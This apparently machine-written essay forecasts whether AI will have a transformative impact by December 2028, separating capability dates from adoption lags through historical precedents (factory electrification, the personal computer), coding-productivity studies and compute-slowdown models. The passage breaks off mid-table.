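# Forecasting transformative AI over two years: plateau, fast takeoff, and the lag between capability and impact

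## Three dates in one forecast: capability, deployment and impact

Transformative artificial intelligence is AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasts of its arrival range from a few years away to the next century. They depend on how soon AI systems become capable enough and how long those systems then take to change the economy and society. People often treat these two unknowns as one.

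A two-year forecast from December 2026 gives the probability of transformative impact by December 2028. Much of the disagreement over that probability concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasters therefore also have to decide how much their estimate should depend on the probability that superintelligence exists by June 2028, eighteen months into the window. Even a forecaster certain that it will exist by then has to estimate what it could change in the remaining six months, and one who rules it out has to estimate what weaker systems could do in two years.

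### From the laboratory to a changed society

A company can have a working system for months before anyone outside may use it, and the public can use it for years before it shows in the figures for output or employment. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, therefore separate three moments. The earliest is the day a capability first exists, most likely inside the company that built the system. Deployment follows, when the capability is part of widely used products and ways of working. Last comes the point at which it measurably moves productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text, which makes it a weak authority for facts. The distinction itself can stand without one.)

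Even the capability date is hard to determine, because benchmarks can show skill at a narrow task, but it is uncertain whether any controlled test could establish the broad capabilities people care about most. The delay between a laboratory success and wide use depends partly on companies' decisions, since a company may hold a system back for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different things.

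The two-year forecast needs the beginning and the end of this sequence:

*impact date = capability date + adoption lag*

The adoption lag is the time between when a capability first exists and when it has a transformative impact. It includes the technology's release, its spread through firms and public bodies, and any reorganization of work needed before it has that impact.

The capability date and the lag are both uncertain, so a forecast needs a probability distribution for each rather than a single best guess. To calculate the chance of impact by December 2028, a forecaster multiplies the probability that the capability arrives on each possible date by the probability that the lag fits into the time remaining, then adds the results. Suppose, for illustration, that the capability has a 20% chance of arriving in December 2027, a 20% chance of arriving in June 2028, and otherwise arrives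 after 2028. Suppose also that the lag has a 10% chance of being under twelve months and a 4% chance of being under six. The chance of impact by December 2028 is then 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.04, or 2.8%, even though the capability has a 40% chance of arriving by then. The size of this drop depends almost entirely on the probability of very short lags, and the typical or median lag hardly affects it.

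That toy sum also assumes the same lag whatever the arrival date, which is probably wrong. If the capability arrives early because AI systems have begun to speed up AI research, those systems may also speed up their own adoption. Early arrival and short lags would then tend to occur together, and the chance of early impact would be higher than in the toy sum.

### What has to arrive, and what counts as impact

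Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most knowledge work about as well as a human professional. Superintelligence (ASI) is the much higher level already described. A still higher level, which one might call deeply powerful superintelligence, could compress decades of technological progress into about a year if given labs, factories and other resources. A system might meet this definition while running in a data centre with no access to a factory, so even at this level the impact date can come well after the capability date.

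Transformative impact is harder to define, because "on the scale of the industrial revolution" gives no threshold that anyone could check. The comparison goes back at least to a 2016 essay for the funder Open Philanthropy, in which Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition becomes concrete enough for a forecast with a deadline if it requires that either AI does half of today's knowledge work or world output grows 15% in a year.

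*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar's analysis of a 2022 forecasting tournament, gives the growth measure a precise form: global real GDP during a year must exceed 115% of the highest GDP reported in any full prior year. Because the comparison is with the highest earlier year, a rebound from a slump doesn't count. The test is also hard to meet in a window that closes in December 2028. On a calendar-year reading, output for the whole of 2028 would have to be 15% above output for 2027. If the first half of 2028 ran 3% above the 2027 average, the second half would have to run 27% above it, so a superintelligence that appeared in June would have to raise world output by about a quarter almost at once. The knowledge-work measure is easier to meet, since AI could take on half of today's office tasks while construction, transport and energy held total output back.

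Forecasts in the same tournament depended heavily on the threshold. In a follow-up survey in the winter of 2022–23, 78 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-range questions) gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as either cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound transformation. They gave a 3.8% chance of growth above 15% by the same year. These probabilities deserve little weight today, because they are old (ChatGPT came out during the survey) and inconsistent. The same group gave only a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, which should be at least as likely as such growth by 2070. But the group clearly considered explosive growth much less likely than human-level AI.

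### Scott Alexander's gaps

The essayist Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *My AI Opinions*, is one of the few published forecasts that give a separate number for each step. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, then estimates three intervals from the date AGI arrives.

The diffusion gap ends when AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs. The superhuman gap ends when AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. The leading AI may be a different system in each field. The "Bostromian superintelligence gap", named after the philosopher Nick Bostrom, ends when an AI in control of labs and factories could produce a century of technological advance in one year.

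| | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | by 2027 | by 2034 | by 2045 |
| Diffusion gap | under 3 years | under 10 years | no figure |
| Superhuman gap | under 1 year | under 4 years | under 10 years |
| Bostromian superintelligence gap | under 2 years | under 10 years | under 50 years |

Alexander deliberately leaves one cell empty because he thinks that by the time the slowest quarter of diffusion paths were complete, other changes would have made the idea of diffusion obsolete. All of his figures assume no catastrophe such as a nuclear war and no international pause on AI research.

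His thresholds differ a little from the general definitions. Ninety percent of knowledge-work jobs is more than "most knowledge work", and a century in a year is more than "decades", so his dates for AGI and Bostromian superintelligence should be somewhat late for the looser definitions. His superhuman level, a collection of systems that beats the best people in 90% of fields, is weaker than superintelligence, which far exceeds them at virtually everything, so its date is slightly too early for superintelligence.

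Alexander argues that current systems are in a sense already clever enough for AGI, and that their remaining faults are confusion, hallucination and difficulty acting on their own over long tasks. The measured length of tasks that AI can complete is growing exponentially, which he thinks points to human-level performance near the early end of his range. He gives several reasons why AGI might take longer: progress may be harder at the top of the human range, where there is less training data; systems may need a kind of continuous learning that current workarounds cannot provide; and computing power may run short around 2028. But AI that improves AI could bring the date forward, and he calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his model. He says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, a group that builds quantitative models of AI timelines, so his AGI dates add little independent evidence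 to theirs.

Alexander bases his ten-year median for diffusion on a comparison with the personal computer. He estimates that about 20 years passed between PCs becoming invaluable for most jobs and most jobs using them, and AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way. Regulation accounts for almost all the probability he gives to diffusion taking more than ten years. Diffusion could be faster than the median if AGI managed its own adoption. A firm that bought it would need no new IT department, because the system could integrate itself and plan the staff's training.

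His median superhuman gap is four years, shorter than his median diffusion gap of ten. This suggests that AI will probably surpass the best human minds before AI of ordinary human ability has finished spreading. The medians alone don't establish this, but if lognormal curves are fitted to his figures for the two gaps, and the gaps are treated as independent, the superhuman level comes first roughly 65% of the time. Much stronger systems would then arrive partway through the adoption lag and might shorten the rest of it. Alexander thinks that once AI reaches superintelligence, its ability to organise its own spread outweighs the other considerations.

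His most likely scenario falls outside the two-year window, with AGI in 2031, more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s, and Bostromian superintelligence at about the same time. That AGI date is three years before his median because his distribution has a long tail of late dates. His forecast allows for transformative impact by December 2028 only if AGI arrives by 2027 and the diffusion gap is unusually short.

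### When researchers answer about different dates

Surveys of AI researchers, which the Berkeley research group AI Impacts has run since 2016, show that a forecast date can shift by decades with the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the full automation of every occupation, again by machines that did the work better and more cheaply, the corresponding dates were 2037 and 2116.

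Both 2047 and 2116 are capability dates, because both questions carried the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The 69 years between them therefore cannot be an adoption lag, though Sarma and colleagues treat them as one in their summary, where they write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task should already be able to do every job, or be very close to it.

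Grace and colleagues do not know what accounts for the difference, but they suspect framing and list some possible causes. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after one that asked for a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a particular surgeon or judge may well make automation feel more distant than thinking of "tasks". The form of the answer also mattered. Researchers who were given a probability and asked for a year predicted that machines would be better at every task in 17 years, while the answers of those who were given a year and asked for a probability implied 34 years.

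These figures are from 2023, and researchers' forecasts have since changed. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the next round of the survey, gives 2042 for machines better at every task and 2098 for all occupations, from 1,580 respondents. The two dates are still 56 years apart, and the difference remains unexplained. AI Impacts collected these answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so even the newest round predates most of the progress of the last two years. Only about 10% of the researchers it invited replied, and people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The trend is clearer than the dates themselves. The date for machines better at every task moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022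 rounds, from 2061 to 2060, but moved 18 years earlier over the next two rounds, to 2042.

The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected much slower progress from human-level AI to something far beyond it than Alexander does. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that AI vastly better than humans at all professions would exist two years after machines could do every task, and a 60% chance after thirty years. Alexander gives even odds of reaching his superhuman level within four years of AGI. The two forecasts start and end at different thresholds, so they do not contradict each other outright.

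By October 2026 some researchers placed the capability date in the past. The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers that month, and according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, while another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The sample is small, and the definition is open to interpretation. For the 22.3%, though, the capability date no longer needs forecasting, and the date of impact depends entirely on the lag between the two and on how stronger systems change that lag.

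An average over respondents also blends three different kinds of future, which are more useful to consider separately when the window is as short as two years. In a plateau, the best AI systems improve for some years much more slowly than they did from 2024 to 2026, so impact by December 2028 would have to come from wider use of systems not much better than today's. In a continued trend, capabilities keep improving at about the recent rate, and firms have to keep up with a technology that changes while they are installing it. In a fast takeoff, AI that automates AI research leads to superintelligence within about a year or less, and the forecast then depends on how much superintelligence could shorten the adoption lag.

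## How long adoption takes, in earlier technologies and in AI so far

In all three futures, the effect of AI by December 2028 depends on how quickly firms and public bodies can adopt it. The best-studied precedents were slow. Electric motors took about 36 years from their first use in an American factory to supply half of the country's factory drive power. The productivity boom that economists credit to the personal computer came about fifteen years after its launch. With a lag of either length, the impact of AI would come long after the two-year window, even if AGI existed today.

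Those precedents are a guide to AI only if the same causes of delay apply to it. To see what those causes are, suppose a language model can settle insurance claims as well as a trained clerk. Before an insurer can use it, somebody has to build a product around the model, with access to the insurer's records and a log that an auditor can read. The insurer then has to reorganize the work. If the system drafts a thousand decisions a day and the same six people check them, the firm can go only as fast as they can check, so it gains little. The staff also have to learn which drafts they can trust. A regulator may insist that a named person sign every refusal, and changing that rule can take longer than all the engineering. Meanwhile, the old claims software still works and the firm has already paid for it, so a manager has little reason to replace it.

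Much of this has to happen in order, because a company can't train staff on a product that doesn't exist yet, or redesign a department before knowing what the product does well. The work also takes money and staff time before it yields anything, so output can fall before it rises.

### Factory electrification

In a factory of the 1880s, a steam engine or water wheel turned a long metal shaft that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried power down to the machines. As Devine (1983) recounts in *From Shafts to Wires*, the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft. All the shafting turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first ran machinery on it the following year.

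The early electric motors only replaced the steam engine. In 1895, one motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. This saved some money where a distant river supplied cheap power, but it did not change how the mill worked. Engineers then gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and eventually gave each machine its own motor. This made the overhead shafts unnecessary, so factories could be single-storey and lightly built, managers could place machines in the order in which materials passed through them, and one department could change its layout without stopping the others. Most of the benefit came from this reorganisation. Some older plants never reorganised and still drove their line shafts with a single motor in the 1960s.

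The economic historian Paul David made the slow adoption of electricity famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), where he used it to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. He reports that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put the motors' share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

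Productivity growth picked up even later than the adoption of electric motors. Devine's figures imply that output per hour worked in manufacturing rose about 12% between 1909 and 1919, and then 72% between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright find that total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, grew by less than 1% a year for some three decades and then by more than 5% a year in the 1920s. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, not only in a few exceptional industries such as car-making.

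Their main explanation for the delay is that existing factories were still usable. An owner with a sound building full of shafts had no reason to tear it down for a better layout, and the new designs spread only when the favourable investment climate of the 1920s led firms to build new plants. Power also had to become cheap, which required large central stations and regional networks, and utilities could build these only after they escaped regulation by individual towns. The end of mass immigration from Europe also helped raise real industrial wages to 50% to 70% above their level a decade earlier, which gave firms a reason to reorganise.

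Britain started electrifying its factories later than the United States but moved faster. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926, Britain built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Britain could copy designs that others had spent decades working out. Firms that adopt AI late should have the same advantage, which is one reason not to assume they will take as long as the first adopters.

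Electrification also never came close to meeting the growth measure of transformative impact, which is a 15% rise in world output in a single year. Even in the 1920s, total factor productivity in the American private economy rose only about 22% over the decade, or 2% a year. Electrification is good evidence about how long it takes to rebuild workplaces, but it didn't produce the explosive growth that some forecasters expect from AI, so it can't be used to estimate how long such growth would take to begin. David and Wright warn against using the curve for electricity to predict the one for computers, since the path depends on decisions that people have yet to make.

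### The personal computer and the productivity J-curve

David and Wright cite estimates that computing equipment provided less than 2% of the services American businesses got from their durable equipment in 1979, and 18.4% in 1992. This growth had little visible effect on the economy's productivity until the second half of the 1990s.

In July 2026, Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng compared industries to estimate the delay between investment in technology and productivity gains. Lichtenberg (2026) reports her results in the Fortune article *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*. Investment in computing and communications equipment was a modest drag on productivity for the first four years, and the gains became statistically significant only after eight years. The effect peaked in year 12 at about 0.6 percentage points. If the release of ChatGPT in 2022 corresponds to the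 launch of the PC in 1981, significant gains from AI would begin around 2030 and peak around 2034.

That conversion depends heavily on the starting date. Chatbots became available in 2022, but agents able to carry out long tasks by themselves arrived later, and counting from their arrival would give later dates. Peng names three causes of the PC's delay: components stayed expensive through the 1980s, many uses such as the internet had little value until enough other people were connected, and firms had to reorganise. The first two should matter much less for AI, because an office that adopts it today already has the computers and the network.

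The remaining cause is reorganisation. Goldman estimates that for each dollar firms spent on computing hardware, they had to spend at least $1.70 on software, data systems and changes to how they worked, and that spending on reorganisation took off only in the mid-1990s. The industries that redesigned their work most thoroughly gained the most, rather than those that adopted computers earliest or bought the most hardware. Hardware investment is now growing faster than it did at the same stage of the computer boom, but reorganisation appears to be moving more slowly than it did in the 1990s. Official figures may miss some of the spending on reorganisation. A survey by the Atlanta Fed, a regional central bank, implies about $280 billion of such spending for AI in 2026.

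Even if AI reached the PC's peak effect a decade early, it would not transform the economy. If world output grows about 3% in an ordinary year, growth of 15% requires an extra 12 percentage points, about twenty times the effect Peng found for computers in their best year.

One theory explains the fall and later rise in her curve by measurement as well as delay. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) note that a general-purpose technology needs large complementary investments, many of them intangible, such as new procedures, trained staff and reorganised data. National accounts record the wages firms pay for this work but often leave out what the work produces.

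For example, a firm with 100 employees might make 100 units a year. If it moves ten of them to redesigning its processes, output falls to 90. The firm still pays 100 people, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. But if the new process is worth ten units, true productivity hasn't changed. A few years later the redesign is finished and 100 employees make 120 units. Measured productivity is now 20% above its starting level, but part of the increase is a return on the earlier investment, like the return on a machine. Official figures therefore understate productivity growth while firms are building this hidden capital and overstate it once they are using it.

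In a 2018 working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that true total factor productivity in the United States was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, because of hidden investment tied to computer hardware and software. They found the largest effect in software and described the effect of AI as small but growing.

The J-curve gives a good reason not to dismiss AI over weak productivity figures in its early years. It is much less useful as evidence that AI will raise productivity, since firms that put time and money into a technology that never works will also show a dip. Only the later rise can separate the two cases, and on Peng's timetable that rise comes after 2028. The gap between the two measures widened by less than five percentage points between 2004 and 2017, and hidden investment on this scale could not conceal a transformation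 that had already happened.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's stages

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this kind of history to argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. Narayanan's presentation of their joint work, *AI as Normal Technology*, separates invention, innovation and diffusion, and divides diffusion into two steps. Each has its own kind of evidence.

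| Stage | What happens | Example | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | researchers develop methods and capabilities | large language models | benchmarks |
| Innovation | companies build products | an AI code editor | uplift studies, which test how much a tool helps people work |
| Diffusion: early adoption | people start using the products | individuals making simple apps with AI | surveys |
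| Diffusion: adaptation | organisations and habits change around them | highly personalised software | economic indicators |

Benchmarks measure progress in the first stage, but economic impact comes in the last. A model can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work consists of other tasks. A product also has to be reliable. A system that invents one legal citation in fifty may look impressive in a demonstration but still be unusable in court.

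Narayanan adds that slow adoption can also slow invention. He argues that models have already learned from the internet and now have to learn by doing, which requires people to use them in real settings. Self-driving cars took decades for this reason. If he is right, slow adoption now would delay AGI itself as well as its effects. His argument is weaker for the many office tasks that can be simulated on a computer, where a failed attempt has almost no consequences. Driving on public roads is a poor guide to how fast systems can learn those tasks.

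Radiology is Narayanan's main example of a job that survived its predicted end. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan notes that nobody has explained this by identifying something radiologists do better than AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. But if the rest of the job is something AI can't yet do, then radiologists are still employed mainly because AI lacks a capability, rather than because of slow diffusion.

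The whole argument also depends on his claim that adoption happens at human speed. This is plausible for a tool that people have to learn, but less so for the self-installing AGI that Scott Alexander imagines. Whether superintelligence would avoid these delays entirely is a separate question.

### What the AI figures measure

In 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text, images and code, according to figures that Narayanan quotes. The same research estimated that people used AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours, and that this raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. The productivity figures are exactly a quarter of the figures for hours, so the estimate amounts to assuming that people get 25% more done while using AI. Usage has grown since then, but the figures still show that a widely used tool can raise productivity by less than 1%, because the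 gain also depends on how often people use it and how much it helps.

The share of firms using AI has the same weakness in a stronger form. A yes-or-no question counts a company where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI agents, so the figure can rise quickly while AI does very little of the work. Even when a company buys AI tools for all its staff, many may not use them. Lichtenberg cites a 2026 survey by WalkMe, a software company, in which more than 54% of workers said that in the past month they had bypassed their employer's AI tools and done the work by hand. In a poll of 2,400 knowledge workers by Writer, an AI company, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence, 29% admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Writer sells AI to businesses, so its figure warrants some caution. Still, this kind of resistance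 is an obstacle that the PC faced to a much smaller degree, because few typists thought it was there to replace them.

Revenue is a better sign of demand, because customers have to pay. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described its revenue growth in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Revenue rose from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, then grew by a few billion more in January 2026. No figure for electricity or the PC rose tenfold a year for three years at a similar scale.

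But Anthropic's revenue is a cost to its customers, and a firm can pay for AI for years without producing more. Revenue also started from almost nothing. Patel puts the world's wage bill at more than $50 trillion, and $10 billion is about 0.02% of that. Three more years of tenfold growth would bring revenue to $10 trillion by the end of 2028, about a fifth of all wages, and the impact would then be obvious without surveys. Amodei says the curve can't continue forever, because GDP is only so large. If revenue kept growing this fast for most of the way to $10 trillion, the adoption lag could fit inside the two-year window.

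Employment is a more direct measure of impact than usage or revenue, and some effects on it have appeared. Lichtenberg reports that, in a database covering 4.6 million American workers, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations is shrinking by more than 4% a year. The decline is too small to show up in totals for the whole labour market.

### Why 180% more coding gave 30% more software

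Software development has the fullest record of how speeding up a task affects the output of finished products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's public code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been equally active in the same week a year earlier, when such tools were less widespread. As a check, they ran the same comparison on coding tools that didn't use AI.

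The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write and edit code alongside the developer; and agents that work alone until a task is finished. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Stage of the work | Output after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
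| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3x |

Commits rose to 2.8 times their earlier level, which is the 180% rise in coding activity reported in headlines, while releases rose 30%. Demirer told MIT Sloan, the business school where he works, that he hears of developers finishing in minutes what used to take a day. They may well be right about that task, but the gain shrinks later, when somebody has to review the code, merge it and decide that the product is ready.

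Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of what the previous stage delivers and the human effort applied to it. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25. This number measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other. At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are worthless; 0.25 is not far from that. For a stage that weights code and review equally, with both starting at 1, the standard formula becomes

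*output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)*

If the amount of code doubles while review stays the same, output rises by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. These figures use equal weights for code and review, chosen for illustration. Each later stage that depends on people reduces the gain further.

The ceiling exists only as long as people do the reviewing, so this result does not prove that AI will always run into human bottlenecks, although it is sometimes taken that way. An AI that could review code as reliably as an experienced engineer would raise both terms in the formula, and therefore the ceiling. The three generations of tools already show some movement in that direction, since releases rose by 10% with autocomplete alone and by 30% with all three.

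More releases also don't necessarily mean more useful software. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, and found that new apps had become more common since mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. Either the extra apps are poor or people take time to discover good ones, and the data don't show which. The data also don't cover software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit might be. So in 2026, in the industry where AI is most advanced, the effect on what consumers used was too small to see.

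### Patel and Amodei on diffusion

Patel thinks that defenders of AI models use slow adoption, or "diffusion", as an excuse when a model fails to do a job. He argues that an AI should be much easier to take on than a person. It can read a company's entire message history in minutes, and its copies can share what each one learns. Hiring a person is risky because the employer can't be sure what it is getting, but a firm that has tested one copy of a model can take on a thousand more just like it. Companies accept the trouble of hiring people and pay them tens of trillions of dollars a year, so they would have a strong reason to adopt AI quickly if it could do the same work.

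Amodei answers that selling to large companies takes time, even when the product is easy to set up. A developer can set up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with almost no effort, yet large enterprises adopt it many months after individuals and start-ups do. At an enterprise, it has to pass legal, security and compliance checks. Executives who don't follow AI closely have to be persuaded that spending $50 million makes sense, then explain the decision to managers two levels down and plan a rollout to 3,000 developers. Some firms are now shortening their usual purchasing process, and Amodei says that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

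His examples show that a lag exists, but the delays they describe last only months and can't explain why a firm that bought the product a year ago still employs as many people as before. He partly agrees with Patel on the larger point, since he doesn't think today's systems are basically AGI held back by paperwork. He says that if what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" existed, everyone in Washington would know it.

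Patel and Amodei differ more over what the models lack. Patel has tried for years to build AI tools for his own podcast, where he needs no purchasing department's approval. He still hires people because he can't teach a model his preferences over six months as he would a human editor. Models perform at about seven out of ten when choosing the best clips from a transcript, even though the task needs only text and so should suit them perfectly. Amodei replies that models can absorb much of this context by reading it, as coding agents do when they read a company's code instead of spending months getting to know it. He sees models' unreliable control of ordinary computer programs as a bigger obstacle, but one that was shrinking. Scores on a test of computer use had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a little over a year. Patel answers that code is unusual because it contains most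 of what a programmer needs to know, and few other jobs leave such a complete record.

Patel also cites a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. Experienced developers working on software they knew well were about 20% less productive with AI tools from early 2025, but believed the tools had sped them up. When METR (2026) tried to update the trial, more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably excluded the people who gained most from it. Lower pay also changed who signed up, and developers who ran several agents at once couldn't reliably say how long each task had taken. METR called the new data unreliable but, after talking to participants, thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before. The original trial is still a good reason not to trust people's own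 sense of their productivity, including that of Anthropic's engineers, but it doesn't show how useful current tools are.

Amodei thinks trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a "country of geniuses" after one or two years. He could stretch that to five, though he is sceptical that it would take so long. The uncertainty also makes him careful about how many data centres he pays for in advance. Alexander expects diffusion to take much longer than Amodei does. Even with a one-year lag, AGI would have to arrive by December 2027 for its revenue, let alone its wider effects, to reach that scale by the end of 2028.

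### Telling a lag from a missing capability

Slow impact so far could be due to slow adoption or to limits in what the models can do. AI companies help separate these explanations because their engineers have the newest models, no purchasing delays and every incentive to use them. If adoption were the main obstacle, these companies should already have seen very large gains. In February 2026 Amodei put the total speed-up from coding models at 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. That is well short of what a firm could expect from AI able to do most of its work, which suggests that capability was the tighter limit at the time. The test is imperfect because AI companies still have to wait for computing power and human decisions, but they face far fewer of the frictions that Amodei describes at his customers.

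The timing of AI's benefits also helps show whether slow adoption or missing capability is holding them back. If organisations are slowly learning to use AI, the benefit from any given model should keep growing for years after its launch, as the benefit from electric motors did once factories had been rebuilt. If capability is the constraint, the benefit should jump when a better model comes out and change little in between. Demirer and colleagues find that the effects on coding follow the dates of major model launches, which favours missing capability as the explanation for the coding stage of software development. The limited effect on software releases is harder to classify. Human review is an organisational bottleneck, but firms need it partly because AI still makes mistakes that people have to catch.

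Over the next two years, new companies could provide the best evidence of whether slow adoption or limited capability is holding back AI's impact. The electrified factories of the 1920s benefited because nobody had to fit them around old shafts, and a firm founded today can likewise be designed around AI, without replacing old software or retraining staff. If such firms match established competitors with a tenth of the staff, adoption lag is holding back everyone else. If they hire about as many accountants and lawyers as other companies of their size, the technology isn't yet good enough. Outside software, there is little systematic evidence either way.

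Adoption would clearly be lagging capability if a system could do a firm's actual work unsupervised for months, and match the employees in a blind comparison, but the firm still didn't use it. Exam scores and benchmark results can't show that a system is this capable, because they don't measure reliability or accumulated knowledge of the workplace, which Patel finds lacking in AI systems. Once a system is this capable, the time until firms use it widely is a direct measure of the adoption lag.

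Which part of the two-year forecast should change depends on why today's AI systems have had little effect. If they can't do the work, their slow spread through the economy is evidence for a later AGI date, but little evidence about how fast firms would adopt a system that could. If they can do the work and firms are slow to adopt them, the capability date may be close or already past, and the estimate of the lag should be longer. A forecaster who uses the same disappointing figures both to postpone AGI and to lengthen the lag has counted them twice. Some of the delay also won't recur, because a company whose legal and security departments have approved an AI supplier can usually switch to that supplier's next model much faster, although it may have to redesign its work again if the new model can do much more.

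## If AI progress stalls: causes of a plateau and the impact that would still follow

If AI has had little effect so far because it can't yet do the work, a two-year forecast depends mainly on whether it keeps improving. Some proposed causes of a plateau would take effect only around 2028, too late to change much by December of that year, while others may already be limiting what AI can do in an office.

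### How capability depends on compute

Compute is the processing power that developers use to build and run AI systems. More compute lets developers train larger models on more data. It also lets researchers run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms that get more out of each unit of compute. A slowdown in compute growth would therefore slow both the scaling of models and the improvement of algorithms.

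Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of this relationship. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. Their model has two equations:

*time horizon = F(A × C)*

*yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ*

C is the compute used for training, E is the compute used for experiments, and A is the factor by which better algorithms multiply the effect of training compute. The exponent β sets how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If F is a power law, so that each tenfold increase in A × C multiplies the horizon by the same factor, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Halving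 the growth rate of compute would then lengthen the horizon's doubling time from seven months to fourteen.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In that scenario, AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

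These dates depend on the strong assumption that only compute limits the search for better algorithms. Under that assumption, even a million AI researchers could not speed up the search, which rules out a fast takeoff from software alone. Adding human researchers to the equations makes little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45%. The evidence for the power law comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and their largest models gained somewhat less than a power law predicts. If that levelling-off is real, AI would become able to do week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

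The model also fits recent progress poorly. METR calculated in January 2026 that the horizon had doubled about every three months since 2024, roughly twice as fast as over the whole period since 2019. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, no faster than the older trend in training compute, so something else must have contributed, probably the new practice of training models to reason through a problem before answering.

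Even if the model is right, a slowdown in 2028 would come too late to matter much for this forecast. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months until January 2028 and every fourteen months after that. In December 2028, AI could handle tasks about 55% as long as it could have without the slowdown, but it would still have improved throughout the two years.

### Chips, power and money

The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* shows how fast the largest training systems have grown. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. A single site in Abilene, Texas, was to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026, with about 160 times the raw computing power, or growth of 3.55x a year.

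Each further step takes longer to build. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the delays in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a 2025 article:

| What the developer needs | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
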